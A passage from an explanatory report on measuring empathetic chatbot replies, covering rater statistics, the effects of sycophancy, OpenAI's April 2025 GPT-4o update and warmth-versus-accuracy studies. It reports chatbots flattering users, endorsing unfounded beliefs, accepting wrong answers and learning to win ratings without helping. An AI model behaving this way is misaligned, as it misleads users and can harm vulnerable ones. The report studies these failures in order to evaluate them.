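| Sentient Eval, Seed-1.6-36B | 58% (42% to 71%) | 45% (31% to 60%) |
| Sentient Eval, Qwen3-235B | 65% (50% to 78%) | 58% (42% to 71%) |

Only the intervals for the 80% and 75% preference rates clearly exclude an even split. Xu and colleagues describe UKA as "generally preferred or competitive", but a 45% rate with such a wide interval doesn't show that the two systems are about equally good. They also conclude that the annotators' judgments reflect UKA's gains on automatic measures. But UKA's automatic emotion score was much higher than the plain prompt's, 73.0 to 59.2, in the setting where it won only 45% of their comparisons.

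*ESC-Skills* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a library of written instructions for emotional support. Three annotators scored replies written with and without the library from 1 to 5, at the same 100 points in existing conversations. The overall average rose by 0.11 for Qwen3.6-Plus, 0.10 for GPT-5.4 and 0.44 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the library "consistently improves human ratings", but they give no confidence intervals for these gains. With 100 replies, a gain of 0.11 is statistically significant only if the standard deviation of the individual gains is below about 0.56 (0.11 × √100 / 1.96). For the gain of 0.44, the limit is about 2.2, so that gain is much more likely to be significant.

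In contrast, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) were cautious about a stronger-looking result in *EmoLLM*. They trained a model to reason about the user's needs and emotions before answering. In a blinded internal check, raters ranked it against two other versions of the same base model on 100 scenarios, 25 from each of four datasets. Its average rank was between 1.43 and 1.48 in every dataset, where 1 is best and chance would give 2.

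A hundred scenarios are enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for a gap that large. The raters are the weak point because Zhang and colleagues don't say how many there were, and the word "internal" suggests that they were co-workers, who might have recognized the new model's style. The paper calls the check "supplementary evidence rather than a formal human evaluation", which is about right.

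Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, steered a small language model toward empathy by altering its internal activity. Three annotators rated 200 replies in emotional conversations, but each of the nine versions of the experiment supplied only 10 to 46 of them. When the model wrote a single reply, the steered version averaged 3.50 for emotional quality and the unsteered version 2.38. This 1.12-point gap had a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.1 and was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The steered version did score significantly higher than two other baselines on some measures. In longer conversations, none of the differences were significant.

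By the researchers' own standard, the human evaluation suggests an improvement but doesn't confirm it. The appendix describes the study as "underpowered to detect moderate effects" and treats corrected p-values between .01 and .05 as only suggestive. All six significant results fall in that range, yet the abstract says that human evaluation "confirms" the improvements are genuine. The annotators' averaged scores were fairly reliable, so collecting more replies would have helped more than adding raters.

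In the ER-EDF study, Jin and colleagues collected 240 judgments from six reviewers across five models and two datasets, an average of 24 for each pairing of model and dataset. For one model, the reviewers preferred the new method every time on both datasets. Even if 24 judgments were independent, the Wilson interval for a rate of 100% would extend down to 86%. Jin and colleagues had collected more judgments (549) to check the example replies they used as references. They recommend using more annotators in future work.

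### Planning the number of judgments

Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a significant difference if a difference of a given size exists. To detect a true preference rate p with 80% power, at the usual 5% threshold, a study needs about this many independent judgments:

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

Lee gives a simpler rule for 90% power, which is to divide 2.63 by the square of the margin over 50%.

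| True preference rate | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 782 | 1,052 |
| 60% | 194 | 263 |
| 65% | 85 | 117 |
| 70% | 47 | 66 |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed. If three raters vote on each pair and their votes have a correlation of 0.4, the number needed rises from 194 to about 349 (194 × 1.8), which takes 117 pairs. With only 40 pairs, the study in the earlier example has about a 37% chance of detecting a true rate of 60%.

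A small study that finds a significant preference will probably exaggerate it. With an effective sample size of 67, the observed preference rate must reach about 62% to be significant. If the true rate is 55%, every significant result in the new chatbot's favor will overstate its lead.

Small margins are common. Among pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive judgments, Lee found that 17.6% were within 10 percentage points of an even split. Lee warns that an inconclusive result for such a pair may mean only that the study was too small, not that the models are equally good.

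Lee also recommends a pilot study of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate the margin. A pilot can show that a plan is hopeless, but it is too imprecise to set the final sample size. In Lee's example, a pilot with 50 judgments gives a rate of 56%, which implies that 731 judgments are needed, but the Wilson interval for that rate runs from 42% to 69%. It is safer to plan for the smallest preference that would affect a decision.

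### Analyzing votes that share a rater or a message

Researchers can use a mixed-effects model to estimate how much raters and messages contribute to the variation in scores. For ratings of two chatbots, a suitable model is:

score = average + gap + rater's generosity + message's difficulty + rater's departure from the gap + message's departure from the gap + error

The gap and the departures from it apply only to the new chatbot's replies. A generous rater who scores both chatbots raises both sets of scores, which doesn't affect the comparison. But a rater with an unusually strong preference for the new chatbot changes the gap. If researchers include only generosity and difficulty in the model, the confidence interval will usually be too narrow. For votes, they can use a logistic version of the model.

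Researchers can also resample the data, a method called bootstrapping. A computer draws 40 pairs at random from the original 40, with replacement, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. It draws the raters in the same way, then recalculates the preference rate from the chosen raters' votes on the chosen pairs. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the rates form the interval.

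Neither a mixed-effects model nor resampling can make up for having only three raters. Three is too few for the model to estimate well how much raters differ. Resampling three raters with replacement produces only ten different combinations, and one draw in nine, on average, contains the same person three times.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring that raters judge more than one item. They used a dataset in which 123 people had each rated the same 350 conversations for safety, and simulated comparisons between a good model and one they had deliberately made worse. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for one measure was .045 when they resampled the raters as people who had judged many conversations. It was .019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation, which makes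 the evidence look stronger than it is.

In another dataset, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. Accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures.

### Dividing a budget between raters and conversations

Once researchers have a rough idea of how much pairs and raters vary, they can compare designs before spending any money. At a true preference rate of 60%, a single vote has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Suppose differences between pairs contribute 0.096, which gives the correlation of 0.4. Suppose also that raters' own preference rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which contributes 0.010. The remaining 0.134 is specific to each vote. Then:

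variance of the preference rate = 0.096 / pairs + 0.010 / raters + 0.134 / votes

The margin of error in the table is 1.96 times the square root of this variance.

| Pairs | Raters | Votes on each pair | Total votes | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 3 | 120 | ±16 points |
| 400 | 3 | 3 | 1,200 | ±12 points |
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 1,200 | ±10 points |
| 120 | 10 | 10 | 1,200 | ±9 points |
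| 400 | 60 | 3 | 1,200 | ±4 points |

The last four designs use the same number of votes, but the one with 400 pairs and 60 raters, each judging only 20 pairs, is by far the most precise. With three raters, the margin would stay above 11 points even if they judged a million pairs.

Research on related problems has found the same limit. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) shows mathematically that when a model learns to predict people's preferences from a fixed number of raters, some error remains no matter how many examples each rater judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) finds that below a certain number of LLM judges, no number of test items is enough to reach the target reliability.

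Studies disagree about how many people should rate each item. Pandita and colleagues recommend more than the usual three to five, and report that two earlier studies also often found extra raters more valuable than extra items. In their own safety data, measures that used the full spread of answers needed the fewest ratings, about 1,000 in total, but often with 100 raters per conversation. That would leave only ten conversations, too few to represent the situations in which people seek emotional support. For the comments rated in batches, one rater each was often enough when the measure kept only the most common answer.

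*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) found that one or two raters per item gave the lowest error for most budgets when crowdworkers checked descriptions of what individual neurons in an AI model respond to. People probably disagree less about whether an item fits a description than about whether a reply is caring, so extra raters would add less in that task than in judging replies.

For the 60% example, a reasonable plan would be 150 pairs with three votes on each, from 30 raters who each judge 15 pairs. Under the same assumptions about variance, this gives about 80% power. If only three raters cast all 450 votes, the power would be about 33%.

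### When each reply needs a reliable score

Some claims are about individual replies, such as which of a chatbot's answers were the coldest or whether an LLM judge ranks replies as people do. For these claims, each reply needs a reliable average score. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from r, the reliability of a single rater:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

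The table applies it to single-rater reliabilities of 0.29 and 0.08, two values that come up again in the next section.

| Raters averaged | Reliability if one rater's is 0.29 | Reliability if one rater's is 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 46 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Researchers would need about 10 raters in the first case and 46 in the second to reach a reliability of 0.80, a common target. In the Japanese study of end-of-life care, a single lay rater had a reliability of 0.28. The average of all 15 lay raters should have a reliability of about 0.85, but an average of three would have only 0.54.

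Training can reduce the number of raters needed. The three annotators in the steering study by Chebrolu and colleagues first rated 75 practice items and discussed their disagreements. The mean reliability of their averaged scores was 0.77 on the practice items and 0.88 on the emotional replies. The latter implies a reliability of about 0.71 for a single annotator. Agreement was lower for longer conversations than for single replies, so longer conversations may need more raters.

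The formula assumes that additional raters would be like the existing ones. Researchers who only want to compare two chatbots' average scores don't need the score for each reply to be as reliable, because errors partly cancel out across replies as well as across raters.

### Many tests and late decisions

Each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. If two systems were equally good in all eight of UKA's comparisons, the probability of at least one false positive would be about 34% with independent tests at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 8, or about 0.006. If the 80% and 75% rates come from 40 independent pairs each, both are still significant at this stricter threshold.

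Chebrolu and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. The largest p-value that meets its limit is significant, along with all the smaller ones. There were 30 tests for single replies. The difference in emotional quality between the steered and unsteered versions had a p-value of .034, the ninth smallest, which was above its limit of 9 × 0.05 / 30 = 0.015. No larger p-value met its limit either, so the difference was not significant.

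A correction for multiple tests works only if researchers count every test they ran. Preregistration makes this easier to check, because researchers publish their plan before collecting data. For a rater study, the plan should name the main question and the main comparison, and fix the numbers of raters and messages. It should also say how the researchers will treat ties, which raters they will exclude, and when they will stop collecting votes. If they test the result after every 40 independent pairs, up to five times, and stop as soon as it is significant, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%.

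Chebrolu and colleagues fixed their steering strength before running the final tests. They say the next step for the human evaluation is a large preregistered study.

### Repeating a published evaluation

The most direct way to find out whether a result depends on its sample is to repeat the study, but this has proved difficult in language technology. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) cites 2023 work by Belz and colleagues on attempts to assess whether earlier human evaluations were reproducible. The obstacles they list are missing information, unresponsive authors and flawed experiments. *Natural Language Generation* (2025) suggests that poor reporting is only part of the problem, since the quality of a text may be hard to measure objectively.

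Unreliable human evaluations can also affect studies that have no human raters. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly use human evaluation to check LLM judges. If three raters with unusual tastes approve a judge, its scores may reflect those tastes in every later study that uses it.

Having new raters judge the same replies tests how much the result depends on the raters. Ruben and colleagues' replication of the 2023 ChatGPT study came close to this, but it used only a third of the questions, so the change of raters may not fully explain why the chatbot's lead shrank. Researchers would have to collect new messages or recruit new writers to test how much the result depends on those samples.

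Anyone who wants to repeat or reanalyze a study needs the messages, the replies, the instructions and every individual vote, labeled with an anonymous code for each rater. Pandita and colleagues observe that standard evaluation data usually lack such codes. Without them, nobody can tell whether a 60% preference rate reflects broad agreement or one rater's strong preference.

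## Testing whether well-rated replies help the person

A study with 400 messages and 60 raters can measure fairly precisely which replies people prefer, but it can't show that those replies help the people who receive them. Suppose the person whose dog died finally tells their manager, and then writes to the chatbot: "She just said 'OK' and went back to her screen. She obviously doesn't care about me." The chatbot answers: "I'm so sorry, that must have hurt. She clearly has no respect for you, and you deserve a better job than this." The user may well give this reply the highest rating for empathy. But its claim about the manager is a guess, and a user who resigns because of it might regret it.

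Researchers could make four different claims about this reply, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim about the reply | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| People like it | Ratings or choices, from recipients if the claim is about users |
| It shows a certain behavior, such as agreeing with the user's view of someone else | Coding by trained people who look for that behavior, with a measure of how well they agree |
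| It is accurate and safe | Comparison with known answers, and review by specialists |
| It leaves the person better off | A later measurement of the person, compared with people randomly assigned to a different chatbot or to none |

Top ratings from users support only the claim that people like the reply. The claim that the reply leaves the person better off is the hardest to support, partly because many people feel better with time. Users who are less upset two weeks after talking to a chatbot might have improved anyway, so researchers need a comparison group.

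### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested whether ordinary readers notice when a supportive reply also agrees with the user's version of events. They took 2,991 posts from four Reddit forums, two for venting and two for advice, and had GPT-5.6 answer each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as the poster's close friend and once as their licensed therapist.

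Two LLM judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, then scored the replies on nine behaviors. For each behavior, a judge decided whether it was present and, if so, rated its strength from 1 to 4. Both judges scored 8,930 of the roughly 9,000 replies. A factor analysis sorted the nine behaviors into three groups whose scores tended to rise and fall together. The examples here are invented replies to the message about the manager.

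| Group | Behaviors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Validating feelings, calming the person, affirming their worth | "It makes sense that her answer hurt." |
| Reframe | Offering another interpretation, explaining a common reaction, gently questioning a moral judgment | "She may not have known what to say." |
| Endorse | Treating the person's guesses as facts, agreeing with their moral judgment of others, raising the emotional intensity | "She has never cared about you." |

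Endorsing the user's interpretation had almost no correlation with soothing (0.04) or reframing (−0.10), so knowing that a reply is soothing barely helps predict whether it also endorses that interpretation.

The friend and therapist prompts both made replies more soothing than the default, but had opposite effects on the other two groups. The table gives each change in standard deviations.

| Prompt | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
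|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Replies written as a friend were 13 percentage points more likely than those written as a therapist to present a guess about someone's motives or the future as fact. Length doesn't explain this. After the researchers adjusted for length, the gap in endorsement between friend and therapist grew from 0.31 to 0.43 standard deviations, while the gap in soothing was no longer reliable. The prompts also affected endorsement more when the person was venting than when they wanted advice.

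Endorsement is sometimes appropriate. If the manager has been treating the user unfairly for years, a chatbot that keeps suggesting innocent explanations could make things worse. Chi and colleagues accept this, and argue that what matters is whether a reply treats an uncertain interpretation as settled.

### What trained and lay raters noticed

To check the LLM judges, two annotators from a university's counseling program coded 60 of the replies without knowing which prompt had produced them. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing, but only a moderate 0.40 for endorsing (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). Each LLM judge's agreement with the annotators' average score for endorsing was about 0.64. This doesn't mean the judges are better than the annotators, because the average of two people's scores is less erratic than one person's.

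The researchers then recruited 94 American adults online. Each read one post and its three replies in random order, without being told that an AI had written the replies. They answered a simplified version of the same questions and rated each reply's helpfulness and desirability from 0 to 4. The study covered 90 replies, with about three raters for each.

The reliability of a single lay rater was 0.29 for soothing, 0.27 for reframing and 0.08 for endorsing. (The paper's table gives 0.27 for soothing and 0.26 for reframing.) Both annotators marked an endorsing behavior as present in 30 instances, and a majority of the lay raters spotted it in 18 of these (60%, Wilson interval 42% to 75%). They spotted 86% of the soothing behaviors and 67% of the reframing ones. False alarms about endorsement were less common, since lay raters marked it as absent in 86% of the cases where both annotators had.

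These results are less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. The 30 instances come from fewer than 30 replies, because one reply could count up to three times, once for each endorsing behavior, so the interval is probably too narrow. The difference between 60% and 67% is also too small to show that endorsement is harder to spot than reframing.

The lay raters' average scores also contained some information about endorsement. Their agreement with the annotators' average was 0.41, about as high as the annotators' agreement with each other. The lay raters were bystanders, so the study doesn't directly test what users can see in replies to their own messages.

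### Testing whether two prompts are equally helpful

On average, the lay raters gave the friend's replies 2.87 for helpfulness, the therapist's 2.78 and the default ones 2.73. Close averages alone don't show that the replies were equally helpful, so Chi and colleagues used an equivalence test. Before the study, they decided to treat the friend's and therapist's replies as equivalent if their averages differed by less than 0.5 points.

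An equivalence test combines two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a lead of 0.5 points or more for the friend, and the other does the same for the therapist. Researchers can claim equivalence only if both tests are significant.

In the researchers' statistical model, the friend's replies were 0.10 points more helpful, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.27, which implies a standard error of about 0.106. The estimate is 0.40 points (3.8 standard errors) below the margin's upper limit of 0.5 and 0.60 points (5.7 standard errors) above its lower limit of −0.5. Both distances are well beyond the 1.645 standard errors that a one-sided test at the 5% level requires. Checking that the whole 90% interval lies within the margin leads to the same conclusion. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test leaves out 5% at one end.

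Half a point is a generous margin. In the experiment by Ruben and colleagues, telling people that a chatbot had written a reply changed its empathy score by only 0.30 points on a scale of the same length. The helpfulness result would also have passed the equivalence test with a margin of 0.3, but the desirability ratings were equivalent only within 0.5 points, not within 0.4.

Raters found the two sets of replies about equally helpful, but this doesn't show that endorsement has no effect on helpfulness. Suppose each extra standard deviation of endorsement made a reply seem 0.5 points more helpful. In the full set of replies, the friend's scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on endorsement than the therapist's, which would add only about 0.16 points, well within the interval. The therapist's extra reframing might also have made up for its lower endorsement. To isolate the effect, researchers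 would need pairs of replies that differ only in whether they endorse the user's view.

Chi and colleagues showed that a chatbot can endorse a user's view without being rated less helpful. They looked only at the first reply to each post and did not measure any effect on users, so their study does not establish whether such endorsement harms anyone.

### Agreeable answers and willingness to apologize

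Endorsement overlaps with sycophancy, which is agreement that pleases the user whether or not it is justified. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) measured both how people rated sycophantic answers and what they intended to do after reading them.

The first test measured how often chatbots side with people who seem to be in the wrong. It used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In every post used, the community had judged the poster to be at fault. Eleven models, including GPT-4o, sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. These models are now out of date, so the figure may not apply to current ones.

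Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four such conflicts and read an answer that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers set up to be sycophantic or not. All the ratings used seven-point scales. The table shows how many points higher or lower participants scored after a sycophantic answer than after a disapproving one.

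| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the answer's style | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated author | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

In every experiment, people gave higher quality ratings to the answers that left them less willing to apologize or change their behavior. A company choosing between the chatbots by those ratings would have picked the sycophantic one each time. Participants also trusted that chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

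The experiments also tested tone separately from agreement. Writing the answers in a warm, human-like style instead of a neutral one did not significantly change whether participants thought they themselves were right or wanted to make amends. Telling participants that a person had written the answer raised its quality rating by 0.64 points but had no significant effect on either outcome. People can therefore rate an answer lower because they think an AI wrote it and still be influenced by it.

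However, the experiments had no neutral condition, so the difference in willingness to make amends might arise because sycophantic answers reduced it, disapproving answers increased it, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral answers as approval. A group that read no answer would have helped separate the two effects.

The main measures were also intentions, which people don't always act on. The closest measure of behavior was a message that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had read a disapproving answer apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Nobody followed up with participants to see whether they reconciled. Reconciling also isn't always the better outcome, especially in the live chats, where the only evidence of who was at fault was the participants'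 own accounts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Favorable ratings have contributed to the release of a sycophantic chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes the kinds of reply that reward signals score highly more likely. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

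Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. But none of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, so the testers had no measurements to weigh against the users' approval. The company finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

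OpenAI describes this as an early assessment and gives no measurements, so it isn't clear how much the thumbs-up data contributed. Users' approval was good evidence that they liked the model, but OpenAI had no comparable evidence about how it behaved in personal conversations. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over behavior problems, even when user tests look good.

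### Whether training for warmth lowers accuracy

A reply can be kind and factually wrong. This is a bigger problem if making a chatbot kinder also makes it less accurate, which researchers dispute.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher argue for the claim in the title of their 2026 Nature paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies to be warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, and tested them on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

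On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, more than the average increase on any of the four tests (4.9 to 8.6 points).

Training a model on new data can make it perform worse, whatever the tone of the data, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on a knowledge test. The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the increase in errors only slightly, to 7.0 points.

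Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, who built the Empathy Preference Benchmark, published a reply in October 2026. They argue that the main cause is the mismatch between training the models on long conversations and testing them on single factual questions. To test this, they trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with warm replies and once with the original replies. The table averages the three models' accuracy on three tests that both papers used.

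| Test | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Accuracy fell by about the same amount with or without the warm rewriting, so warmth doesn't seem to have caused the drop for these models and tests.

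The main difficulty for this explanation is that the cold models learned from the same conversations as the warm models but were mostly unharmed. A mismatch between conversations and tests should have harmed both. The main text of the reply does not discuss this result. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth, so training on cold, concise replies may have made up for some of the damage. The reply also used about ten times as many conversations and only small models. Researchers could settle the matter by training the same models on original, neutral, warm and cold versions of the same conversations, with one model doing all the rewriting.

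Some results in the reply also suggest that warmth can make a model less accurate and less honest. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every answer, its accuracy on general knowledge fell from 73% to 62%. They hadn't trained the model, so training data can't explain the drop. In a separate experiment with training data that better matched the tests, models that learned to be warm all the time became less honest in all three cases, while models that learned to save warmth for emotional messages scored higher on honesty each time. A preliminary attempt to reward a model directly for empathy also weakened its factual recall and honesty.

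The reply provides little evidence about sycophancy. On its sycophancy test, the three models avoided the sycophantic answer only 4% to 6% of the time before any training, so warmth could hardly have made them more sycophantic.

The two papers suggest that being warm in every answer can reduce accuracy, but that much of the accuracy lost after training may be due to the training data. GPT-4o-mini got its best general-knowledge score when instructed to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, so the loss may be avoidable. All of these models are small or old by late 2026, so a company should test its own chatbot instead of relying on either paper.

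Such tests need to include emotional messages. When Shi, Mehreen and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, the accuracy of one small model fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering. Chatbots can also miss a possible crisis. Quartz describes a test in which a user said they had just lost their job and asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 meters. The chatbot listed bridges, a reply that could have scored well for accuracy.

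### Ratings and step counts in a coaching study

To test whether ratings predict later outcomes, researchers have to collect both from the same people. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* studied inactive people who wanted to exercise more. They chatted with a GPT-4o coach on WhatsApp every two days for six weeks. The coach switched each week between an unempathetic version, a standard one and one that followed a clinical model of empathy. After each chat, participants reported their recent step count and rated the coach's advice.

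| Version | Average step count | Usefulness of advice (1 to 5) | Intention to follow it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unempathetic | 4,741 | 4.06 | 4.36 |
| Standard | 5,217 | 3.96 | 4.33 |
| Clinical empathy | 4,885 | 3.87 | 4.23 |

The version with the highest ratings had the lowest step count, but none of these differences was statistically significant, so this is at most weak evidence that ratings are a poor guide to results. The analysis covered only 13 of the 33 people who started, and they counted their own steps. According to the abstract, average steps increased more with the more empathic versions, but this difference wasn't significant either.

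Two results did favor the clinical version. Participants' intention to follow its advice, and their confidence that they could, each rose faster than with the unempathetic version, by 0.011 points a day, or about 0.08 points over a week on a five-point scale. Steps rose by about 69 for each day in the study, whichever version people used. Some participants said that having to report to the coach kept them going, but the study had no group without a coach, so it can't show that the coach caused the increase.

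People who quit may also have been reacting to the coach. Of the 18 who dropped out, 9 had last talked to the unempathetic version, 6 to the standard one and 3 to the clinical one. If the version made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 22% of the time.

The paper reports no test of whether the ratings predicted the steps. It does report that participants tended to rate the advice as more useful when an LLM judge found more warmth in the conversation, but the correlation was only 0.25, and usefulness is another rating. Thirteen people would also be too few for a convincing test. With one rating and one outcome per person, a correlation would have to exceed 0.55 to be significant. Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 with 80% power takes about 85 people.

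A study of this question also has to separate differences between people from changes within each person. Cheerful people may give high ratings and walk a lot, even if the coach has no effect on either. Researchers who have several weeks of data can use a model like this:

next week's steps = a + b × this week's steps + c × person's average rating + d × (this week's rating − person's average rating) + error

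The coefficient c measures whether people who give higher ratings also tend to walk more. The coefficient d measures whether people walk more after weeks in which they rated the coach higher than usual, so it is the better guide to whether ratings can substitute for results.

Research on human therapy gives some reason to expect recipients' judgments to be informative. According to Quartz, an analysis of 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients found that the bond between therapist and patient was one of the most consistent predictors of successful treatment. But the bond may partly result from the improvement, since patients who are getting better may feel closer to their therapist. The bond also develops over many sessions, so a stranger's rating of one written reply may not be similarly predictive.

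### A layered test plan

Chi and colleagues recommend combining users' ratings, coding by people with clinical training, and LLM judges that monitor many conversations. A company that wants to claim its chatbot helps people, for example that a warmer version helps those who are grieving, also needs to check accuracy and safety and to follow users over time.

Accuracy and safety checks should come first, because they can catch dangerous replies before any user sees them. The company could put the same factual questions to the old and new versions, on their own and inside sad or angry messages, and compare the error rates. Some of the messages should contain a false belief, such as that a common medicine killed the dog. Specialists should write and review the messages that hint at suicide or other dangers. Even if 300 tests produce no harmful replies, the true rate could still be as high as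 1% (roughly 3 divided by the number of tests).

Next, trained coders should look for particular behaviors in whole conversations, since a chatbot that questions a user's assumption in its first reply may accept it by the fifth. Coders will probably agree more often on "Does the chatbot state as fact something the user only suspects?" than on "Is the chatbot sycophantic?" Two people should code the same 100 or so conversations independently. If they agree well enough, the company can compare an LLM judge's codes with theirs for each behavior and, if those match well, use the judge for the remaining conversations.

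Recipients can then try both versions, knowing they are talking to a chatbot, and rate how well each one understood them and whether they got what they wanted. The company should ask again a week later. Someone who loved the reply about the disrespectful manager may think differently after learning that the manager had also lost a pet that month.

For the follow-up, the company should randomly assign users to the old or new version and choose the main outcome in advance, such as the score on a validated grief questionnaire after four weeks. It could also record behavior, such as whether people went back to work or talked to a friend. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 392 people in each group. If the company expects a quarter to drop out, it needs to recruit about 523 per group. It should try to get final answers even from people who stop using the chatbot,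 because those it helped least may be the first to leave.

Before it sees any results, the company should decide what it will do if they conflict. It might agree, for instance, not to release a version if the coders find more unfounded agreement or the error rate rises by more than one percentage point, even if users prefer that version. OpenAI had no such rule in April 2025, when it had to weigh favorable user tests against a few experts' unease.

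The follow-up also shows whether users' ratings predict how they are doing four weeks later. If the ratings do predict this, the company can rely more on them when it tests small changes. It should still repeat the follow-up from time to time, especially if it uses the ratings in training, because a chatbot can learn to get higher ratings in ways that don't help users.
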